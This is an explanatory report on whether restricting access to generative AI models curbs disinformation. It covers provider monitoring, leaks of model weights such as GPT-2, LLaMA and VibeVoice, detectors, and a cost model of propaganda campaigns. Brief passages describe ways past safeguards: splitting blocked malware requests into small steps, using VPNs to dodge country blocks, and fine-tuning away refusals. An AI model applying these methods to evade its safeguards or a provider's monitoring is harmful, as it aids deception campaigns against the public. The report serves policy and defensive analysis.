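# Restricting access to generative AI models to limit disinformation, and the problem of openly released weights

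## How restricting access to generative models is meant to limit disinformation

Disinformation is false or misleading content spread with intent to deceive. Generative models, which are AI systems that produce text, images, audio or video, make such content cheaper to produce. One proposed defence is to keep propagandists from using capable models. A developer can withhold a model, close accounts, refuse customers in certain countries and protect the model's files from theft. This defence has a large gap because some developers publish models for anyone to download, and a developer cannot monitor or stop the use of a model that runs on someone else's machine.

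Much of the worry concerns influence operations, which are organised, usually covert efforts to shape opinion or politics in a target population. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023), a study by researchers at Georgetown University, Stanford and the AI company OpenAI, defines an influence operation as a covert or deceptive effort to influence an audience's opinions. Under this definition the message can be true or false, so influence operations overlap with disinformation but are not identical to it. Operators often deceive people about who is speaking. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes operators in Russia who promoted a self-described expert community called the International Burke Institute. Of 36 articles that OpenAI sampled from the institute's website, 34 were copies of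 work published elsewhere, including some genuine scholarship under the wrong author's name. A filter that caught only false statements would miss much of this material.

### Weights, and who can run them

Developers build a language model by training a neural network on an immense amount of text. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts text well. The weights, sometimes hundreds of billions of them, are stored in files, and anyone with those files and enough computing power can run the model.

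Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples to change its behaviour. It costs far less than training a model from scratch, which in 2022 cost tens of millions of dollars or more for a leading model. Goldstein and colleagues describe a researcher who fine-tuned a public model on posts from the message board 4chan, then used software to post its output more than 30,000 times in three days.

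A hosted model stays on its provider's computers, and customers use it through a website or a programming interface (API) that lets their own software send requests. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Strictly, a model is "open-source" only if the developer also releases enough code, and enough information about the training data, for others to study and rebuild it. People use the two terms loosely, and Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues note in *Beyond Release* (2025) that the field has not agreed on what "open source" means for AI. Self-hosting is running a downloaded model on computers one owns or rents. Many people use open-weight models without self-hosting, because other companies run those models and sell access to them.

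### One story and four places to stop it

*OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (NPR, 2026) traces one deception most of the way from its invention to its effect. According to their own memos to superiors, Russian operatives posed as a regional education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Some Ukrainians admire Bandera as a leader of the drive for independence, but many Poles revile him because his movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place at a school. In response to a Polish news report about the event, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament proposed barring entry to anyone who declares support for Bandera. By then, the story in circulation was about a real event, and the deception about who had requested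 it and why was no longer visible.

It is unclear whether a model wrote the message to the schools. The operatives used OpenAI's ChatGPT mostly to write those memos, and AI-made fakes were a minority of their work, though Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reported that they also used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents. If a model had written the message, someone would have had to build a model that could produce a plausible official letter, and the operatives would have needed steady access to it, a route to the public, and an audience inclined to believe what it read. Goldstein and colleagues sort the possible countermeasures by these four needs.

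| Point of intervention | Examples of countermeasures | A difficulty with them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Building the model | More detectable output; limits on collecting training data; controls on AI chips | Most need many developers or governments to act together |
| Access to the model | Stricter usage rules; new norms for release; security against theft | No effect on models that are already public |
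| Distribution of the content | Platforms and AI providers trace AI text together; checks that a person is posting | Encrypted channels, and platforms that do not take part |
| The audience's beliefs | Media literacy teaching; tools that help readers check claims | Some warnings make people distrust accurate reports too |

Access restriction belongs in the second row. Its attraction is that a company that already runs a model can change its rules for customers on its own. The surest measure in the first row is not to build large language models at all, but Goldstein and colleagues consider that extremely unlikely to happen.

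One objection is that influence operations worked before language models existed, and that writing was seldom what limited them. Ben Nimmo, who investigates such operations for OpenAI, made this point in 2024 in KQED's *OpenAI thwarts influence operations by Russia, China and Israel*, saying that AI increases volume and improves translation, but an operator still has to get the material in front of people credibly. In the Peruvian case, schools and newspapers did that, and no AI provider could have closed off those channels. According to NPR, OpenAI also found that campaigns placing stories in established outlets seemed to reach more people than those built on fake social media accounts.

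However, good writing can help an operation get its material distributed. The same NPR report covers an Iranian operation that used ChatGPT to pitch and polish long articles under the names of seven invented authors. Small outlets around the world published almost 100 of the articles. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence operations at Clemson University, thought an Iranian operation would have struggled to do this a few years earlier. Without access to the model, operators like these might not be able to place their articles.

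### What a hosted provider can do

A hosted model runs on the provider's computers, which receive each customer's request and send back the output. The provider can therefore see the customer's account, network address, payment method, prompts and outputs, and can stop the exchange at any point. All the restrictions described below depend on the model being hosted this way.

The bluntest way to restrict access is by country. OpenAI's *Supported countries and territories* lists where people may use its API. In *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*, OpenAI warns that it may block or suspend accounts that connect from anywhere else, and that it will block customers who use payment methods from outside the supported countries.

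Providers use identity checks to establish who a customer is and what they want the model for. OpenAI at first required applicants for its GPT-3 language model to describe their intended use, and could cut them off if they strayed from it. It later moved to a faster, more automated sign-up. Goldstein and colleagues see a general commercial pressure on companies selling access to drop slow reviews of paying customers. Identity checks also vary in reliability and, as Solaiman and colleagues point out, require providers to collect personal data.

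Developers restrict individual requests by training models to decline certain tasks and by placing filters around them. OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, for instance, screened out requests for "violent, adult, or political" pictures. Users can get around a refusal by breaking the task into smaller requests. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea* describes Russian-language operators who, after ChatGPT blocked their direct requests for malware, asked for coding help one step at a time. Propaganda is probably harder to refuse than malware because the requests look ordinary. The Burke Institute's promoters, for example, wanted short posts recommending articles, and marketing departments want the same kind of post.

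Monitoring can catch misuse that the model doesn't refuse. A provider can cap the number of outputs per customer, which hampers mass commenting but does little against someone who needs only ten good articles. It can also store outputs and compare them with suspicious posts that a social media platform sends. Small edits defeat an exact comparison, and a looser comparison is less certain, but Goldstein and colleagues think a provider could still trace a large enough campaign with reasonable confidence.

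A provider that finds a disinformation operation can ban its accounts and share its findings with other companies and the authorities. Sharing matters because one provider may see only part of the operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a likely Russian operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts for generating video, apparently for use in other models.

Almost all of these controls stop working when the model runs on the customer's own computer, because the developer can no longer check network addresses, search logs or close accounts. Trained refusals remain because they are part of the weights, but anyone who has the weights can try to remove them by fine-tuning. Customers of a hosted model can do that only if the provider sells fine-tuning as a service, and Solaiman and colleagues report that even this kind of fine-tuning can override the safeguards.

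### Three kinds of unauthorised access

People who get past these controls do so in quite different ways, and the provider keeps a different amount of control in each case.

The most common case in OpenAI's reports is a barred user who gets an account anyway. OpenAI does not serve Russia, so the Burke Institute's promoters connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location by routing traffic through another computer. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) describes accounts, likely in China, that did the same while producing comments and cartoons against American technology policy. Country rules kept neither group out, but because both used a model on OpenAI's machines, the company could watch them and eventually ban them. Banned operators can try again, and the Russian video operation was a repeat offender.

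Someone who steals credentials can use another customer's account. Software that calls an API identifies itself with a key, a string of characters. Solaiman and colleagues list stolen and leaked keys among the general security weaknesses of APIs, but do not tie the problem to propaganda in particular. The thief gets the same filtered, logged service as the rightful customer, and the provider can cancel the key. Country and identity checks are less useful here because the rightful customer has already passed them, and the records lead first to the victim.

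The provider is in a much worse position if an outsider obtains the weights of a model it has not released, because its bans and monitoring do not apply to the copy. It may have a legal complaint against the thief, but it cannot shut the copy down. Goldstein and colleagues name espionage and insiders at AI companies as possible routes. They write that a company can find some of its weaknesses by hiring teams to simulate such attacks, but probably not all of them.

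### Lawful download

Someone who downloads an open-weight model has the same technical freedom as someone who steals a closed one, but has broken no rule in getting it. Better security does not help, as Goldstein and colleagues observe, because nobody needs to steal a public model. A licence may forbid deception, but its terms are hard to enforce, especially against a user the developer cannot observe. Download sites can remove a model, which makes it harder for newcomers to find, but existing copies remain, so the developer's control depends almost entirely on the decision to release.

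Releasing a model's weights openly also weakens other companies' access restrictions. Goldstein and colleagues described a collective action problem among hosted providers, in which a propagandist can move to the provider with the weakest rules and each provider has a commercial reason to keep its own rules light. A propagandist can also switch to an open-weight model, which no provider can later restrict. Banning a propagandist from a hosted model therefore removes roughly the advantage that model has over the best downloadable one. The researcher Micah Musser has tried to estimate what this advantage is worth in money. It may be smaller than general rankings suggest, because a modest public model fine-tuned for one narrow task can do that task very well.

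The same comparison applies to a developer deciding whether to publish a model. The marginal risk of a release is the harm it adds beyond what existing models and other tools already allow. The size of that risk has become a central dispute in American policy on open weights.

### Available and usable

Not everyone can use a model that anyone may download. Solaiman and colleagues distinguish availability, whether a developer has released something, from accessibility, whether a given person can do something with it. They group the obstacles to accessibility under resources, technical usability and utility. Solaiman works at Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models for download, and so has a stake in the subject.

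The resources needed to run an open-weight model are mostly hardware. In early 2025, running Meta's large open-weight model, Llama 3.1 405B, at reduced numerical precision took at least eight Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $25,000 each, or $200,000 in total. The chips cost about $300,000 for the same model at its original precision, and $256,000 for DeepSeek v3, a Chinese open-weight model. Servers, electricity and staff were extra. These prices go out of date quickly, and users can rent chips instead of buying them. Small models don't need these chips. An 8-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its larger reasoning model could run on a personal computer.

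A user without the hardware can also buy access to an open-weight model from a company that hosts it. In early 2025, hosted access to Llama 3.1 405B cost about $16 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one). But the host, like the provider of a closed model, can log requests and close accounts. To avoid any provider, a propagandist needs the hardware and someone who can set it up.

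A user's skill and a model's interface may affect access as much as money does. In the talk *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*, Solaiman (2025) asked the audience who had used a language model through a text box and who had hosted one themselves. Far fewer had hosted one, even at an event for people who work on AI. A closed model with a good website can therefore be easier for a malicious amateur to use than an open one. Goldstein and colleagues describe how propagandists who wanted photorealistic fake faces for profile pictures once had to run an image model on their own equipment. Websites then began offering such faces to anyone, and the pictures became common in influence operations. The researchers think this might well not have happened without the easy-to-use tools.

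A model's usefulness depends partly on whether it works in the language the operator needs. Meta listed eight languages for Llama 3.1, not including Polish or Ukrainian, while DeepSeek v3's list had several dozen, including both.

These obstacles hinder small operators most. Free software now handles much of the setup, and propagandists can use it too. Governments, which Goldstein and colleagues think are often the most effective propagandists, can pay for a few hundred thousand dollars' worth of chips and hire engineers to run them.

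## Models withheld, leaked and withdrawn: GPT-2, LLaMA and VibeVoice

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model, GPT-2, but declined to publish it in full. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, and could continue a short opening passage for a page or more in the same style. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI listed the malicious uses it could imagine, including misleading news articles, impersonation, automated social media posts and spam. It published a much smaller version and withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the training data.

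OpenAI wrote that some researchers could already reproduce its work, but that withholding the model would initially limit how many organisations did so and give the field time to discuss the consequences. It seems fair to judge the policy by this fairly modest aim of gaining time.

Specialists in language processing mostly disliked the decision. Writing the next day in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, Howard (2019) reported complaints that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had held it back to get attention. OpenAI itself found that it usually took a few tries to get a good sample, that about half the samples were reasonable on familiar topics such as Brexit, and that the model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

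### Four sizes in nine months

OpenAI then published GPT-2 in steps, from the smallest version to the largest. Its report on the process, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), explained that the gaps between releases left time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. OpenAI gave outside partners the larger versions early to study. One of these groups, at Cornell University, asked people to rate the credibility of text from three of the four sizes.

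| Released in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility score out of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February | 124 million | no score reported |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

OpenAI cited these scores when it published the full model, a release that Synced (2019) reported on 5 November. The largest version's output was only slightly more credible than that of the version before it, so releasing it seemed to add little risk. This is marginal-risk reasoning, but OpenAI had set the baseline itself by releasing the August model, which anyone could already download. That model had brought the bigger rise in credibility, from 6.07 to 6.72. A developer can probably justify every release in a series this way if each model is only a small step beyond the last.

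An earlier Cornell study, by Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain, compared GPT-2's output with real journalism. OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had generated a number of samples and chosen which ones to show, roughly as a propagandist would. The 72% therefore reflects human selection as well as the model's writing, and the selection may account for much of the result.

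Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material, and showed that the resulting models could write propaganda for each ideology. They did not show that any extremist group was using GPT-2 this way, or that the propaganda would persuade readers.

OpenAI and its partners also studied detection. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's output, but considered this too weak to use alone. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 articles are machine-written and the detector misclassifies 5% of each kind. It will catch 95 machine-written articles but also flag 495 human-written ones, so about five in six flags will be wrong. OpenAI thought a working system would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. At 99.9%, the detector in this example would wrongly flag about ten articles. OpenAI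 also found that fine-tuning a model made its output harder to detect, and a propagandist could easily fine-tune a model once its weights were public.

### Grover and the case for publishing a generator

Another group shared this fear but argued for publication. *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) described Grover, a model that writes news articles from details a user supplies, such as a headline, a date and the name of a publication. The researchers, at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, trained it on 120 gigabytes of news. Its largest version was the same size as the full GPT-2.

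The team had Grover rewrite articles from known propaganda websites, then paid online workers to rate the originals and the rewrites. The rewrites averaged 2.42 out of 3 for trustworthiness, compared with 2.19 for the originals. The workers judged whether an article read as if it came from a trustworthy source, which depends heavily on style, and the team did not measure whether they believed the claims. Grover's imitations of articles from reputable outlets scored lower than the originals.

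The researchers then adapted Grover to detect machine-written news. They gave each detector a large archive of real articles and 5,000 articles that Grover had written. Grover identified its own output with 92% accuracy, while the best other detector reached 73%.

The likely explanation is the way such a model generates text. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. To avoid nonsense, the software discards the least likely tokens and draws from the rest, for example keeping only the most likely tokens that together account for 96% of the probability. Human writers sometimes choose a token from the discarded 4%. If the model's probabilities are accurate, the chance that a human passage of 200 tokens contains no such token is 0.96^200, or about 1 in 3,500. A long text with no unlikely tokens is therefore suspicious. But to detect this, a detector has to identify which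 tokens the generator would have rated unlikely, and a copy of the generator is the best guide to that.

Propagandists who turn off the filter leave a different trace. Zellers and colleagues found that unfiltered text drifts further from human writing as it gets longer, and that text was hardest to detect when the filter was at an intermediate setting.

Detection also depended on which articles the defenders had to train on. With only a few from the propagandist's own generator, accuracy stayed around 50%, the level of chance. When defenders could add articles from a smaller version of Grover, they needed only 16 to 256 from the propagandist's generator to reach about 78%. Accuracy fell below 81% when the generator was larger than the detector, and rose above 98% when the detector was larger. Zellers and colleagues concluded that keeping generators private would leave defenders with little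 recourse.

I think this is a good argument for giving defenders the weights, and a weaker one for giving them to everybody.

Zellers and colleagues first limited the largest version of Grover to researchers, then released it fully some months later, once other groups had published large models of their own. In *Why We Released Grover* (2019), Zellers also proposed a compromise in which reviewers would study the code of a smaller model and vote on whether to publish the full one. Wider publication also helps propagandists practise. When OpenAI released its GPT-2 detector, it acknowledged that adversaries could use the tool to learn how to avoid detection.

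Even a perfect detector of machine-written text could not tell whether a text was disinformation. Zellers and colleagues pointed out that some honest news sites publish automatically generated articles, and propagandists still write falsehoods by hand.

### The replication of GPT-2

By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. But for a while nobody published a model as large as the full GPT-2. Hugging Face and the Grover team explicitly adopted staged release, and the start-up AI21 Labs published only a small version of its own text generator. A voluntary norm therefore held among several organisations for about half a year.

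Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 and published the weights between OpenAI's August and November releases. According to *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, the students had no previous experience in language modelling. They adapted the Grover team's published code and rebuilt the training data as OpenAI had, by collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Their model performed about as well as GPT-2 on most of the standard tests they tried. Google provided the computing, which would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices. The students argued for publishing the weights on the grounds that many others could replicate the model and that defenders needed such models to detect fake text.

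The restriction therefore lasted just under nine months for GPT-2 itself, or a little over six months if the Brown model counts as equivalent. OpenAI's description of its method, another team's code and a moderate amount of computing were enough to build the Brown model without stealing anything.

On the day of the full release, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss GPT-2's potential for spam and phishing, but had found no working code, instructions or actual cases. This finding covered only the smaller versions, since the largest had just come out, and OpenAI could not observe what people did with downloaded copies. The delay may have prevented misuse, or there may have been little to prevent. The second seems more likely, because GPT-2's output required so much sorting. OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as such models grew more reliable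 and coherent.

The delay may have mattered more as a precedent. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review in August 2019 that the field would need past examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, praised the gradual approach but doubted that it had warranted "all the fanfare". Staged release remains a common recommendation and has entered debates about regulation.

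### LLaMA

Later developers had less success controlling the timing of releases. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before the planned release of the weights. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked 12 days later.

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters, on 24 February 2023. In *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), Meta argued that researchers without large computing budgets could not properly study language models, and that this slowed work on faults such as bias and the generation of misinformation. It offered the weights under a non-commercial licence to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry, and approved applications case by case.

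Meta gave approved applicants copies of LLaMA's model files, so it had none of the controls a company has when it hosts a model on its own servers. Restricting access depended on every recipient keeping the files private.

Meta's restriction on access to LLaMA lasted a week. On Friday 3 March, somebody posted a download link on 4chan, and the model quickly spread, CyberScoop reported. The link used BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which people who download a file also pass pieces of it to others, so there is no central server to shut down. One person asked Meta to add the link to its page on GitHub, a site where developers share code.

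VICE's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported that Meta did not deny the leak, acknowledged that some people had tried to get around its approval process, and defended the process as a balance between responsibility and openness. Meta also appears to have sent copyright takedown requests. GitHub notified one user of such a request, and that user's copy went offline. By then, 4chan users were saying they had LLaMA running on their own machines.

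In June 2023 Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the leading Democrat and Republican on the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They argued that Meta should have foreseen the leak, and asked how many researchers it had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered offering access through an API or a controlled environment on its own computers. They accepted that open models help researchers find faults and keep a few companies from dominating the field, but objected that nobody can correct a released model once criminals have it.

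The senators also compared LLaMA with ChatGPT. Asked to write a message in which the sender pretends to be someone's son and asks for money, ChatGPT refused and LLaMA complied. This shows that LLaMA had weaker safeguards, but not that the leak caused much harm. The actual uses the senators cited were automated Tinder conversations and a Stanford chatbot built from LLaMA, which its makers took down partly because it gave false information. They named no disinformation campaign, and the rest of their concern was about what spammers and other criminals might do later.

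Six weeks after the letter, Meta released Llama 2 with weights that the public could download and, in most cases, use commercially. It is unclear how much the leak influenced this decision. Withholding later models may have seemed less worthwhile once a capable one was in circulation, but the senators noted that Meta's chief AI scientist had already described open models as key to the company's commercial success. Researchers later found that a Russian propaganda network was using Llama models, but Meta had released those models deliberately, so the finding is evidence about open release and reveals little about the effects of the 2023 leak.

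### VibeVoice

On 25 August 2025, Microsoft released VibeVoice-TTS, a model that turns a written script into speech and can produce up to 90 minutes of conversation among up to four speakers. In a notice dated 5 September on the page for Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025), the company announced that it had removed the code because people had used the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent".

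Microsoft did not describe the misuse. Elsewhere on the page, it warns that synthetic speech can be used for impersonation, fraud and disinformation, and any of these could have prompted the removal. The notice alone does not show that the release led to a disinformation campaign.

Microsoft withdrew the code after it had been public for about eleven days, too late to take it out of circulation. Users had posted a backup by 4 September, the day before the date on Microsoft's notice. They have since added support for fine-tuning, which lets people adapt the model to a new voice. The withdrawal removed a convenient official source, but anyone willing to search could still find a copy.

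Microsoft's actions were only partly consistent with an attempt to recall the model. In 2026 its page still linked to the weights of the version with 1.5 billion parameters, although Microsoft had disabled the online demonstration. Hugging Face's *VibeVoice-7B-hf (Transformers-compatible version)* also offered a larger version that could produce 45 minutes of speech. In an earlier notice, Microsoft (2025) described the code page as disabled "until we are confident", which suggested a pause. In the later notice, the company says only that it removed the code.

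Microsoft restricted voice customization in its next speech model, VibeVoice-Realtime, before releasing it in December 2025. The model came with ready-made voices in an embedded format, which Microsoft said would reduce the risk of deepfakes. Users who wanted a custom voice had to contact the company. This restriction was in place before anyone could copy the model, but its effectiveness depends on how hard it is for outsiders to rebuild the missing feature, and the backup of the earlier model already gave them an alternative.

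### Copying, leaking and theft

These attempts failed for different reasons, but in each case copying the model was far cheaper than training it. Zellers and colleagues put the cost of training the largest Grover model at $25,000, plus $10,000 for collecting the data. Copying the finished weights costs almost nothing. The largest LLaMA model, at two bytes per parameter, takes up about 130 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary portable drive.

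A restricted release is more likely to leak as the number of recipients grows, because any recipient can easily copy and share the files. If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is about 4% with four recipients and about 87% with 200. The 1% figure is only illustrative, but the number of recipients may help explain why OpenAI could share the full GPT-2 with four research organisations for months while LLaMA leaked in a week. OpenAI also used a legal agreement with its partners. Such an agreement can deter a leak or punish the person responsible, but it can't recover leaked files.

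A released model gives propagandists less of an advantage as better models appear, even though copies of it remain available. Someone planning a campaign today would have little reason to choose GPT-2. Delaying a release by six months can therefore help if platforms and researchers use the time to prepare, even when everyone expects the model to become public eventually.

None of the three cases involved a known break-in at the developer. Better protection against hackers would not have stopped the Brown students, who built their own model, or the people who copied VibeVoice while it was public. It might not have stopped the LLaMA leak either, since Meta was already sending the files to outsiders. Security against theft matters more for a model that its developer keeps entirely in-house and that few others can afford to replicate.

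In 2024 the research organisation RAND published a study of this problem that matched defences to different kinds of attacker, from amateurs to the best-resourced states. RAND advised developers to keep fewer copies of the weights, let fewer people access them, harden the software through which employees use the model, and guard against insiders as well as hackers. It judged that full protection against the most capable states was not yet possible and would take years to develop.

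Developers have since put more effort into slowing down thieves who do get in. In 2025 Anthropic announced that it had begun to limit the rate at which data can leave the systems that hold its weights. This works because a customer's answer is a few kilobytes of text, while the weights of a large model run to hundreds of gigabytes. At a limit of one megabyte per second, copying the 130 gigabytes of the largest LLaMA model would take 36 hours, which gives security staff some time to notice and cut the connection.

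## What restriction costs a propagandist: Musser's model

A propagandist who loses access to a hosted model can switch to an open-weight model or write by hand. In *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, Musser (2023), a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), estimated in dollars how much more these alternatives would cost. The estimate covers the cost of producing short social media posts, but not of distributing them.

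### The inputs

In Musser's model, a propagandist pays employees an hourly wage, w, and each employee writes L posts an hour, so a human-written post costs w/L.

When the office uses a language model, employees prompt it, read each output, and approve or reject it, sometimes after a light edit. They review outputs α times faster than they could write posts, so each output costs w/αL in wages. Running the model adds a computing cost, IC, to each output. A share p of the outputs is good enough to post, so the office needs 1/p outputs on average for each post. A usable post therefore costs (w/αL + IC)/p.

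If the model is hosted, its provider may notice what the office is doing. Each output has a probability λ of being detected, and each detection costs the office a penalty P. Musser assumed that a banned operator regains access, for example by opening a new account, and that this takes between half an hour and two hours of paid work. Monitoring therefore adds Pλ to the expected cost of each output, including those the office rejects, because the provider sees them all.

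| Input | Meaning | Range | Midpoint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| w | hourly wage | $1.41 to $9.53 | $5.47 |
| L | posts written by hand per hour | 5 to 25 | 15 |
| α | speed of reviewing relative to writing | 2 to 10 | 6 |
| IC | computing cost per output | $0.0006 to $0.024 | $0.0123 |
| P | cost of each detection | 0.5 to 2 hours' wages | $6.84 |

Musser drew 10,000 random combinations from these ranges and mostly reported averages. The other two inputs, p and λ, have no fixed range because they depend on the model, the task and the provider.

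Let p1 be the usable share of the hosted model's outputs, p2 the usable share of the open-weight model's, and FC the fixed cost of setting up the open-weight model. The expected cost of n usable posts is then:

- by hand: n × w/L
- with the monitored hosted model: (n/p1) × (w/αL + IC + Pλ)
- with the open-weight model: (n/p2) × (w/αL + IC) + FC

If the two models cost the same to run and the open one costs nothing to set up, the hosted model is the cheaper of the two as long as

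Pλ < (w/αL + IC)(p1 − p2)/p2

The left side is the expected penalty per output. The right side is the cost of producing and checking one output, multiplied by the hosted model's percentage advantage over the open one. If the hosted model is 7% better, the office will tolerate an expected penalty of up to 7% of that cost.

### Ten million posts

Musser's standard example is a campaign of ten million posts, which is large but realistic for a government. Twitter's published records of inauthentic accounts between 2018 and 2021 have long gaps, but they suggest that operations tied to Serbia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey each posted more than that.

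This example uses the midpoint of every range and assumes that 75% of the hosted model's outputs are usable, compared with 70% of the open model's. An employee spends four minutes writing a post but only 40 seconds reviewing a model's output. Ten million handwritten posts cost about $3.65 million. To yield as many usable posts, the hosted model has to produce 13.3 million outputs, at about 7.3 cents each including review, for a total of $0.97 million before any penalties. The open model has to produce 14.3 million, for $1.04 million.

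| If the propagandist's alternative is | The alternative costs | Monitoring can add at most | Detection rate at which the propagandist leaves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| writing by hand | $3.65 million | $2.67 million | 2.9% per output |
| an open-weight model | $1.04 million | $70,000 | 0.08% per output |

The provider could add up to $2.67 million to the propagandist's costs if no open model were available, though it would have to catch about one output in 34 to do so. When an open model is available, the propagandist switches to it once the provider catches about one output in 1,300, so better monitoring beyond that point adds nothing more to the propagandist's costs.

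The $70,000 ceiling equals n(w/αL + IC)(1/p2 − 1/p1), so it does not depend on the detection rate or the penalty. If a provider made each ban ten times as expensive, the propagandist would leave sooner, but switching to another model would cost the same. The ceiling also applies if the provider trains its model to refuse, blocks the propagandist's country or shuts the model down. The propagandist would still need only $70,000 more, an increase of about 7%.

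The ceiling assumes that the propagandist knows the detection rate and switches in time. A propagandist who underestimates the rate can lose more. Musser's penalty covers only staff time, not the accounts and posts that an operation may lose if the provider shares its findings with social media platforms.

Holding the number of posts fixed may also be a mistake, since an office could spend its savings on a bigger campaign. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) found in *Generative propaganda* that a propaganda site with ties to Russia produced more disinformation after it adopted generative AI. At the midpoints, the $3.65 million that pays for ten million handwritten posts would pay for 37 million with the hosted model or 35 million with the open one. Taking away the hosted model would therefore do little to limit the volume.

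### Musser's own results

On average across the random draws, a model becomes cheaper than human writers once about 25% of its outputs are usable. In 95% of the draws, this threshold falls between 12% and 51%. Setting every input to the midpoint of its range gives a threshold of 20%. The average is higher because slow reviewing raises the threshold by more than fast reviewing lowers it.

A model whose outputs are usable 75% of the time would save about $3 million over ten million posts, or roughly 70% of the cost of writing them by hand. In 95% of the draws, the savings fell between $430,000 and $9.4 million.

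If human writing were the only alternative, the provider would need an average detection rate of about 4% per output to deter the propagandist completely. Rates below 0.1% would make little difference. A 10% rate would eliminate the whole saving, but CSET's *How Much Money Could Large Language Models Save Propagandists*, Musser's summary for policymakers, describes that rate as extremely hard to achieve.

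Musser's sensitivity analysis gives a ceiling of $740,000 for the case with an open model, compared with the $70,000 above, for the same usable shares of 75% and 70%. The higher figure does not follow from the paper's inequality, which gives about $70,000 at the midpoints and about $96,000 when averaged over the full ranges. The more general equation in the appendix adds only a term for fixed costs, so it gives the same results when those are zero. An earlier passage in the paper also puts the ceiling below $250,000 for a wider gap, with an open model that performs 90% as well as the hosted one. Multiplying by the penalty P one time too many would give about $760,000, so a slip of that kind may explain the printed figure.

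Musser also asked whether a propagandist should pay to improve an open model. In the paper's example, fine-tuning one cost about $600, based on a Stanford project whose model performed roughly as well as GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time. If the fine-tuned model performs as well as a hosted model whose provider detects 0.1% of outputs, the propagandist recovers the $600 after about 130,000 outputs.

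Training a model from scratch is much harder to justify. Suppose training costs $4.6 million, an estimate for OpenAI's GPT-3, and all of the resulting model's outputs are usable, compared with 85% of a fine-tuned open model's. Training then pays off only after about 410 million outputs. Political scientists have estimated that the Chinese government fabricates about 448 million comments a year, above this threshold. But Musser points out that the work is spread among many officials, none of whom would recover the investment alone. Whoever paid for the training would also risk someone publishing a better open model before the investment was recovered.

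### Campaigns without reviewers

Employees' time makes up most of the cost in these examples. At the midpoints, checking an output costs about six cents and producing it costs a little over one cent. A propagandist who posts every output unread, including the unusable ones, pays only for the computing, so ten million usable posts cost $164,000 with the hosted model and $176,000 with the open one.

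The most that monitoring can add to the propagandist's costs then drops to about $12,000, and the propagandist stops using the hosted model once the detection rate reaches 0.013%, or about one output in 7,800. If human writing were the only alternative, the maximum added cost would rise to about $3.5 million. Automation therefore makes restriction more valuable if there is no open model, but almost worthless if there is one.

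In 2023 Musser thought most operators would keep human reviewers, except perhaps in campaigns meant only to distract people, where the quality of individual posts hardly matters. That may no longer be true. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) concludes that small open-weight models on ordinary hardware make fully automated production feasible. The models in that study maintained invented personas very consistently, which could help an operation last but might also help investigators recognise it.

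Reviewers may be worth paying for reasons that Musser's model leaves out. *How Persuasive Is AI-generated Propaganda?* found that editing GPT-3's prompts or selecting among its outputs made its propaganda more persuasive, but Musser counts only whether a post is usable. He also leaves out the possible gain from replacing the clumsy translations and repeatedly copied messages that have helped investigators identify operations. Some propagandists might value better writing more than savings on wages.

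### Small campaigns

The fixed cost of an open model matters much more in a small campaign. For 10,000 usable posts, handwriting costs about $3,650 and the hosted model about $970. The open model costs about $1,040 to use, plus $600 if the operator fine-tunes it, for a total of $1,640. Monitoring can therefore add as much as $670 to the cost of the hosted model before the operator switches to the open one. That is an increase of 69%, compared with 7% in a larger campaign.

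Restriction may therefore hurt amateurs and small contractors the most, relative to their budgets. However, as CSET notes, a small operation may keep using a hosted model even when it knows the provider is watching, because setting up another one is not worth the expense.

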